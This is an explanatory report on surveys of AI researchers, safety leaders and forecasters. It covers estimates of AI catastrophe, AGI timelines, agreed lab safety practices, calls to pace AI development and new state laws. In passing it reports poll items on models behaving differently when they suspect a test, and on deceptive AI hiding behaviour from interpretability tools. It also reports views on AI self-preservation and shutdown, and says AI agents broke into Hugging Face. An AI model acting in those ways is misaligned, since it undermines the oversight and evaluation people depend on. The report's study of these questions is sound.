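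By 2026, leaders surveyed at the Summit put other work ahead of technical research for new resources. Each could pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States led the list. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent. This result is compatible with AE Studio's, because AE Studio asked technical researchers which methods were promising, whereas the Summit's organisers asked a mixed group where extra resources should go. Someone can think interpretability is excellent and also think it has enough money.

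Respondents to two rounds of online polls in the summer of 2026 raised some of the doubts about specific methods. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, ran the first round in June for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. One statement was that researchers underrate aligning AI to specific values relative to control, by which the organisers meant getting AI to defer to humans. One respondent agreed and called control "a waste of time". Another saw control as an easier and safer stopgap that might gain a few years, and preferred it to a half-finished alignment method that could backfire.

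In the second round, *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, respondents considered whether benchmarks will become useless because models can tell when they are being tested. One argued that developers could build tests from records of real use, so that even a slightly superhuman AI would be unsure whether a situation was real. Another replied that this uncertainty is enough to spoil a test, because a model that sees a 30 percent chance that it is being tested may still behave differently from one that suspects nothing.

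The strongest doubts were about interpretability. In CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking*, which reports the second round, 84 percent of voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 researchers that CaML had polled privately beforehand was almost evenly split, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist thought the tools would fail only if developers put strong training pressure on a model or let it influence the training of its successors. On that view, whether interpretability is worth pursuing depends partly on how carefully developers use it.

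### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how alignment researchers as a whole would answer. The predictions about research directions were accurate. Respondents knew that evaluations and interpretability were popular and that theory was not.

Respondents were much worse at guessing their colleagues' other beliefs. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They also predicted that their colleagues thought alignment research and work on making AI more capable were incompatible, when most rejected that view (two people said these questions were unclear). Respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they thought their colleagues would be.

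One possible reason is that people's publications and jobs show which research agendas are popular. Beliefs about timelines are less visible, and those who expect AGI soon may talk about it more. AE Studio's parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists fits this explanation. Respondents overestimated how promising other effective altruists considered work on AI risk, and their guesses were closer to the priorities of the movement's large funders than to the opinions of its members.

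### Suffering and non-human minds

Most of the work described so far is about what happens to humans. CaML's polls also covered animals, possible suffering in AI systems, and "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The second round drew 1,444 votes on 15 statements, or about 96 per statement. The panel answered 14 of the statements.

The panel and public voters differed most on whether extra work on s-risks is now more important than extra work on existential risks. Voters leaned against (−1.2) and the panel leaned in favour (+1.2). The panel's answers varied widely (standard deviation 3.2), so its average has a margin of error of almost 2 points either way.

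The choice of panellists matters more than the arithmetic. One critic estimated that about five of the 14 panellists work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and that two more concentrate on suffering, and doubted that close to half of core alignment researchers specialise in these subjects. CaML accepted the point and agreed that its panel leaned towards s-risks. The public vote was also biased, because people could vote only on the Effective Altruism Forum, although the organisers advertised the polls elsewhere.

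Both groups doubted that work on s-risks is on track, and only 3 of 73 voters thought it was. Eighty-nine percent of voters agreed that if developers keep training AI systems to have traits such as honesty, compassion should be one of them. CaML did not put this statement to the panel. A dissenter pointed out that compassion is ill-defined and could make an AI system more paternalistic or less so.

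Voters disagreed most about whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering (standard deviation 3.1). Their comments suggest that the two sides were often making different comparisons. Those who agreed tended to compare the attention AI safety researchers give animals and digital minds with the amount of suffering at stake, while those who disagreed compared it with the much smaller amount of attention most people give the subject.

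## How do their views compare with those of other experts?

Most people who build or study AI don't work on safety. As a group, they estimate a much lower risk of AI catastrophe than safety researchers do, though more than half of them don't consider it negligible. Economists, policy staff and professional forecasters have also given estimates. But the surveys used different questions, and some of the most quoted differences between groups are due to the questions rather than to people's views.

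### AI authors

The best-known figures for AI authors come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They tried to invite everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people replied (15 percent of those they reached). They asked about half of the respondents how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, but a long tail of high answers raised the mean to 16.2 percent. Of the answers, 47 percent were at least 10 percent.

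Other respondents, chosen at random, answered one of two variants of the question. One asked about the same outcome caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 percent. The other asked about the outcome within 100 years, and the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 14.4 percent.

The variant with a time limit comes closest to the question that safety leaders answered before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. Their median was 25 percent. The Summit question covered catastrophes from any cause, but even if a third of the 25 percent were for causes other than AI, the remaining 17 percent would still be more than three times the AI authors' figure.

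The Summit's attendees also answered more than two years after the AI authors, who may have become more worried in the meantime. AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that runs the survey of AI authors, repeated it in 2024. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but the group's blog still listed none in January 2026. Earlier surveys give some reason to doubt that the median has moved far. AI authors' median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

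Many AI researchers are both hopeful and worried. Grace and colleagues asked everyone in their survey to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities to five outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one.

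AI authors also take the alignment problem seriously, but they don't think it is urgent. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask and still not give them what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. They did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, whereas safety researchers, judging by their choice of career, do.

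Part of the reason may be that AI authors expected human-level AI later. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey but 14 years later than the Summit's median date for AGI, 2033. The true difference in outlook is probably smaller, because the Summit set a lower bar (90 percent of job roles) and its respondents had seen two more years of progress. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast moved to 2116, so none of these dates is very reliable on its own.

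### One greatest worry

A larger survey seems to contradict the AI authors' 5 percent. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, and received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024. They sorted the 3,718 written answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories. Existential risk came up in only 3.4 percent, less often than malicious use (10.6), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1).

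The two results are compatible because one is about priorities and the other is about probabilities. A researcher might think AI has a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction and is certain to flood elections with false information. That researcher could reasonably name false information as the greater worry because it is nearer and far more likely. If everyone in the survey held this view, nobody would have named existential risk, but the median probability would still be 5 percent. Conversely, a person who puts extinction at 1 percent might name it as the greater worry because nothing else would be as bad.

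In Grace and colleagues' survey, respondents rated their concern about 11 possible dangers of the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals was not in the top five, yet the same group gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5 percent.

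The 3.4 percent for existential risk also depends on how the team in London drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent) separately. Someone whose greatest fear was a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would probably have been counted under malicious use. Since one answer could fall into several categories, the five listed here cover at most 12 percent of researchers, and at least seven in eight named something else.

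O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. This is doubtful, because 51 percent of respondents to their survey agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed (the team did not define AGI). Only 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed, so believing that AGI will come is evidently not enough to make extinction a person's main worry.

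### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the different estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the few safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to.

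Participants rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for seven of the statements:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
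| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

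The safety researchers' unrounded averages are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. With so few people, only the large gaps between the groups mean much. One of the largest is about the off switch. The gap about whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself is small enough to be due to chance. If this holds in a bigger sample, the groups disagree less about whether an AI would resist its operators than about whether the operators would win, which is the last step in the three-step argument used by the invented researchers Ana and Ben.

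Field found that the answers tended to go together, and describes two camps. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They expect AI to have no goals of its own and believe it can be switched off. They also think the risks are overstated and would like AGI sooner. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives, and they want more caution.

The two camps are a useful simplification, but many people don't fit neatly into either. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some people also combined beliefs from both camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. These add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both.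 The two beliefs are consistent if someone thinks the risk is real but smaller than people often claim.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field also tested whether participants knew some basic ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field reports in the summary that 21 percent had heard of it, but the detailed results imply that 37 percent knew at least a little about it. By either figure, most participants didn't know the idea. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem.

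The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field takes this as a sign that knowing little about safety keeps concern low, and recommends explaining the concepts first when communicating the risks.

Concern could equally lead people to read. Someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to study it, and terms such as instrumental convergence come from writers who were already worried. A third possibility is that believing existing methods can produce AGI gives people a reason both to worry and to read. The safety researchers in Field's sample were much more inclined to believe this. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, but that measures how persuasive a passage is and provides little evidence about the effect of years of familiarity.

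Grace and colleagues' much larger survey found the same pattern. AI researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9 percent, while those who had thought little about it gave 5 percent. It is again unclear whether thinking about the question makes people more concerned. Grace and colleagues note, about a similar result, that people may think about a subject because they are concerned.

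Still, these medians suggest that knowledge could explain only a small part of the disagreement. Even if thinking about the question raised people's estimates by the full 4 points, that would cover only a fifth of the distance between the AI authors' 5 percent and the safety leaders' 25 percent. People who had barely considered the subject also gave 5 percent, so AI authors can think the risk worth mentioning without having read the safety literature.

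In a more dramatic comparison, the paper reports that 71 percent of those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. This comparison is best ignored, because the paper also gives a median of 5 percent on the same question for people who had "thought more". If these are the same people, the figures can't both be right, since 71 percent answering above 10 percent would put the median above 10 percent too.

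Fifty-five percent of the AI authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that people's concerns about future AI risks are largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Field's results lend this view a little support, since the more concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning. That difference was much smaller than the difference in knowledge of safety concepts.

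### A panel that answers every month

The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, whose members answer new questions every month. Its experts include people outside AI research. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, made up of 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, and members of the US public.

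Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panellists forecast the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The organisers asked for the probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and for the likely year if so. The median expert gave 80 percent and 2050, while superforecasters gave 80 percent and 2047.

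The year 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the date at which its overall chance reaches 50 percent is later. For an expert who gives AGI an 80 percent chance before 2100, five-eighths of that chance must fall before that date. The median expert put half of the chance before 2050 and three-quarters before 2065, which places the date in the late 2050s. The Summit's attendees gave 2033, even though their definition included manual work. Waiting for a majority of a panel to agree would add some delay, but hardly 20 years.

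LEAP's members now expect AI to have a larger effect on society than they did in the summer of 2025. Both then and in this wave, they rated its likely effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among those who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Experts now give a 35 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did.

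The next wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, was about disasters. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. They answered once for a world of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and once for a world of rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

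| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Panellists said that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first, which is the hope behind the "accident leveraging" that Cappelen and colleagues discuss. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public gave 35 percent.

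The 2 and 10 percent figures each assume a particular speed of progress, so neither is an overall estimate of the risk. Someone who considered only these two scenarios and thought them equally likely would estimate 6 percent. Even if the median expert were certain of rapid progress, their estimate would be only 10 percent, well below the Summit's 25 percent. The Summit's attendees also put AGI in 2033, which is later than AI matches the best humans in the rapid scenario. Expectations about speed therefore don't seem to explain why safety leaders give higher numbers.

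The choice of outcome might explain the difference between the LEAP and Summit estimates. LEAP counted mass death, while the Summit counted extinction or permanent disempowerment. An AI takeover that left nearly everyone alive would count only for the Summit, and a disaster that killed a billion people but was followed by recovery would count only for LEAP. Buck Shlegeris's estimates showed that one person can give very different probabilities for takeover and extinction.

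An older forecasting tournament is more helpful because its organisers asked several groups the same question. In 2022 they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38 percent among 88 superforecasters, 3 percent among AI experts and 4.75 percent among 15 specialists in existential risk. The existential risk specialists also gave the highest figure there, but they were much closer to the AI experts than the Summit's leaders are to AI authors.

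### Which results can be compared

Surveys can differ even more in what they mean by "catastrophic." MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 international experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. This finding isn't directly comparable with LEAP's far less alarming forecasts, because the thresholds are so different. The University of Queensland (2026) described the panel's catastrophic outcomes as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. LEAP's threshold is the death of 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people. A cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses but killed nobody could meet the first definition but not LEAP's.

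The last column of this table marks which results can be set against each other.

| Who and when | Question | Result | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders at the Summit, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% | AI authors' 5%, roughly |
| AI authors, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | Median 5% | Safety leaders' 25%, roughly |
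| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Each other only |
| International experts, late 2025 (MIT) | Catastrophic outcomes within five years, at a much lower threshold | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Nothing else here |
| AI researchers, June–July 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | The one thing that most worries them | 3.4% named existential risk | Nothing else here |
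| AI experts, published 2025 (Field) | Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers 1.6, academics 3.3, industry 3.6 | Each other only |
| Safety leaders at the Summit, February 2026 | Year with a 50% chance of AI that can do over 90% of job roles | Median 2033 | The two dates below, roughly |
| AI authors, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Year with a 50% chance of machines that can do every task | 2047 | The dates above and below, roughly |
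| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Year a majority of the panel agrees AGI exists, if before 2100 | Median 2050 | The two dates above, once adjusted to the late 2050s |

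## On which safety and governance practices do experts agree?

Experts with very different estimates of the risk often endorse the same precautions. The clearest evidence is a survey from spring 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, sent a list of 50 precautions to 92 experts, and 51 (55 percent) replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

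Each item was a statement about what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies that aim to build AGI, along with Microsoft and Meta. Respondents rated the statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". They had to respond to 30 statements and could skip the other 20.

The average rating was 1.39. For a typical practice, 85 percent of respondents agreed and fewer than 5 percent disagreed. Seven practices won the agreement of 98 percent:

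- assessing a powerful model's risks before release
- testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as a talent for manipulation
- paying outsiders to audit models before release
- red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses
- restricting who can use a model and how
- monitoring how people use it
- reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it

Only one practice lacked majority support. About 42 percent agreed that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, and most of the rest were neutral or didn't know. The most opposed statement was that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any that exist, and only 16 percent (six people) disagreed with it.

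Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. They probably would not have invited an academic who thought AGI was a fantasy, so this is a consensus among people who already took the subject seriously.

### Lab staff, academics and civil society

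Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI labs, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society (think tanks and nonprofits). Lab staff gave the highest ratings overall, even though the rules would apply to their own employers. The table shows these ratings and some of the statements on which the groups differed.

| AGI labs should… | Lab staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Average of all 50 statements* | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
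| Let researchers from other labs examine powerful models before deployment | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify the government before deploying powerful models | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify people a model will harm before deploying it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Lab staff were relatively supportive of letting other researchers examine their models but less supportive of telling the government about them. They also supported pausing development when a lab finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities less than other respondents did (1.4 against 1.9).

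None of the differences on single statements was statistically significant. The overall differences between lab staff and the other two groups were significant, but the test treated each rating as if it came from a different person. Because one enthusiast could contribute 50 high ratings, the test overstates the strength of the evidence. The lab staff in the sample were also experts in safety and governance, whose views may differ from those of the colleagues who build and sell the models. The labs already used some of the listed practices, including red teaming, so their staff were partly endorsing current practice.

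### How people who disagree about risk can agree about precautions

Ana and Ben, the invented researchers from the first section, estimated P(doom) at 18 percent and 1.8 percent. Suppose they both think a proper risk assessment before each release and a ten-year pause in development would each remove a tenth of the danger. Either measure would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 1.8 percentage points on Ana's estimate, but by only 0.18 points on Ben's.

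Whether they support a measure depends on what it costs. Suppose they agree that a risk assessment is worth its cost if it lowers the probability by 0.01 points, and that a pause, which costs much more, is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by a full point. Both will then support risk assessments, but only Ana will support the pause. More generally, they will disagree only about measures that must lower the probability by between 0.18 and 1.8 points to be worthwhile. Most of the 50 statements describe things a rich company could do without giving up its main business, so it isn't surprising that people with very different estimates supported them.

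People can also want the same precaution for different reasons. Someone afraid of bioterrorism will want labs to test whether a model can help design a virus, and someone afraid of a rogue AI will want them to test whether it seeks power. A sceptic might support both tests because they expect the models to prove harmless.

### What general wording conceals

Nobody disagreed with the statement that labs should take "extensive measures" to evaluate the risks of powerful models before deploying them. But the statement didn't specify who would do the risk assessment, how long it would take, what result would block a release or who would have the final say. Someone who wants regulators to be able to veto a model and someone who thinks an internal company memo is enough could both have agreed strongly.

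Support in the survey was weaker for two statements that added a detail to the same risk assessment. The average rating fell from 1.9 to 1.0 for the statement that labs should do the assessment before using a model internally, for example to write the company's own code. The statement that they should repeat it after significant updates to a model averaged 1.1, with 14 percent against. Both details matter much more now that AI companies use their own models to do AI research.

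Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, but call this "a feature, not a bug", because broad support for a practice gives people a reason to work out the details. They also didn't specify when labs should start following the practices. Some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two, and others of the period just before AGI. Respondents could also interpret words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficiently dangerous" differently. For example, someone who thinks no model will ever be dangerous enough to justify a pause can still agree that labs should pause if a model is sufficiently dangerous.

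Vague wording doesn't always increase agreement, though. Support was a little lower for releasing models in stages (1.3) and for offering access only through an interface the company controls (1.2). Schuett and colleagues suspect this is because the right approach depends on circumstances the statements didn't mention. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, probably because they had never heard of it.

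A 2026 survey of 111 US national security practitioners and policymakers shows the same pattern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 93 percent favoured "some regulatory standard", which could mean anything from a voluntary code to a licence, and that 85 percent wanted oversight in place before AI systems became highly capable. Respondents agreed less on the more specific question of whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI built for cyber operations. No answer won a majority, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

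### Ranking research priorities

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 survey. The closest equivalent is a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank that wanted to find out where research funding would do the most good. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

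Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale of 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average ratings "importance" and "tractability", and multiplied them to get a "promise" score out of 25.

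| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
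| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The order of the top five means very little. Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 18.4, putting it outside the top five. Monitoring AI agents came fourth, but more than twice as many people rated it, so its score is the most trustworthy of the five.

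The broader pattern is more believable. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities, and practical work scored higher than theory. AE Studio's respondents had similar preferences in 2024, and dangerous capability evaluations also ranked near the top in the 2023 survey of practices. All three groups therefore favored testing, although they answered different questions and some people may have taken part in more than one survey.

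Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Some were security engineering, such as controlling access to models and protecting their supply chains. Others were attempts to understand models in depth, including work on eliciting their latent knowledge. The tractability scores came from a question about spending $10 million over two years, so the low scores don't show that the work is hopeless. A funder with $200 million and ten years might reasonably put these areas first.

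O'Brien and colleagues are encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both counts. But that standard is easy to meet. The team had looked for respondents mainly among people who had written leading papers in each area and asked them to rate fields they knew well, so many were in effect judging whether their own work was important and deserved money.

The rating scale also let respondents avoid setting priorities, because they could give every area a 5. The 2023 survey had the same weakness. A question that forces people to choose, like the Summit organisers' request for no more than three sub-fields, reveals more about priorities. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes another useful survey, which would ask experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which methods are most promising for each. The paper predicts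 contradictory answers and no clear majority, in contrast to the near-unanimity of 2023.

### Slowing down

Pausing is the most demanding item on the 2023 list, and it still averaged 1.6. But the statement only covered pausing if a lab detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has since done something similar, pausing parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

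Support for slowing the whole field is harder to measure. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in a summer 2024 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 percent were in favour. However, someone could oppose the fastest possible development and still be content with the current pace.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This does not show that researchers have changed their minds since 2024. The figure combines two policies, so nearly all of the support could be for slowing down a little rather than stopping. What we can conclude about the field also depends on whom the organisers asked, how many replied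 and whether the question assumed that other companies and countries would slow down too.

Support for pausing AI can depend heavily on the conditions. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an online poll of people interested in AI risk, the most popular option was to pause now if the whole world did the same. Pausing unilaterally got almost no support. Voters also favored pausing after a disaster or if progress sped up greatly, and strongly opposed never building AGI. Only about 30 people voted, and they chose to take part, so the poll can't show what researchers in general think. But many of those voters could honestly have answered either yes or no to "Should we pause AI?", depending on how they interpreted the question.

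The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind similarly said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

### What signatures can show

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They warned that this research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

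The statement asks for the means to slow down, without asking for a slowdown now. Someone who thinks the danger is slight can support it as insurance, much as Ben supports risk assessments. The signatories' comments show that the wording was broad enough for people with different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and hoped that companies would start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned in a later version of the statement that a bad implementation could make things worse.

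The number of people who signed the statement grew quickly. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. One version of the statement lists 1,171 people, and a later version lists 1,386. The increase may only mean that more people had heard about the statement, since late signers could have agreed with it from the start.

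The count also doesn't show what share of employees agree. The 1,386 signatories are 14 percent of those who could have signed if that group numbers 10,000, but 46 percent if it numbers only 3,000. The size of the group is unclear even in principle, because the signatories include people at smaller companies as well as the largest ones. As with the posts supporting Jacob Coxon's warning, people who stayed silent didn't necessarily disagree.

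Survey organisers know how many people they invited, so they can calculate the lowest possible level of support among them. Fifty of the 92 experts invited in 2023 agreed that labs should assess risks before deployment. Even if all 41 who didn't reply disagreed, 54 percent of those invited would still have been in favour. The same calculation isn't possible for *Pacing the Frontier*.

One advantage of signatures over anonymous answers is that they show who is willing to be associated with a position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, which makes it hard for their companies to dismiss the idea later. Their signatures may also have put some pressure on employees to sign, or made it easier for those who already wanted to.

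The US administration has been less receptive and has largely resisted binding AI regulation. Axios quoted a Treasury official as saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". That objection applies to a unilateral pause, which the employees had not requested.

### Which practices have become law

Schuett and colleagues described a simple path from practice to law, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them and governments make them compulsory. Three US states have now passed laws that cover some of the practices in the survey, though there is no evidence that the survey influenced them.

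California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

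Incident reporting averaged 1.7 in the 2023 survey, in an item that covered near misses as well as accidents but set no deadline. California and New York have now set deadlines that differ by a factor of five. The frameworks overlap with another popular proposal, that labs should publish their strategies for keeping their systems safe and aligned, which averaged 1.5. Whistleblower protection was not among the survey's 50 practices, but one respondent suggested adding it.

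Illinois's yearly audits of developers only partly match what the experts endorsed most strongly. The experts gave outside audits of each powerful model before deployment an average rating of 1.8, and audits of how a company governs itself 1.3. Illinois's audits are closer to the second kind, and a company could release several models between audits.

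## How do sampling and question wording affect the results?

The surveys described so far produced median estimates of an AI catastrophe ranging from less than 1 percent to 30 percent. Part of that range reflects real differences of opinion. The rest comes from how the organisers chose whom to invite, who replied, how people read the questions and what form answers had to take. The survey of AI authors by Grace and colleagues is the best one for studying these effects, because they tested several versions of their questions and critics have examined their methods closely.

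### Who is on the list

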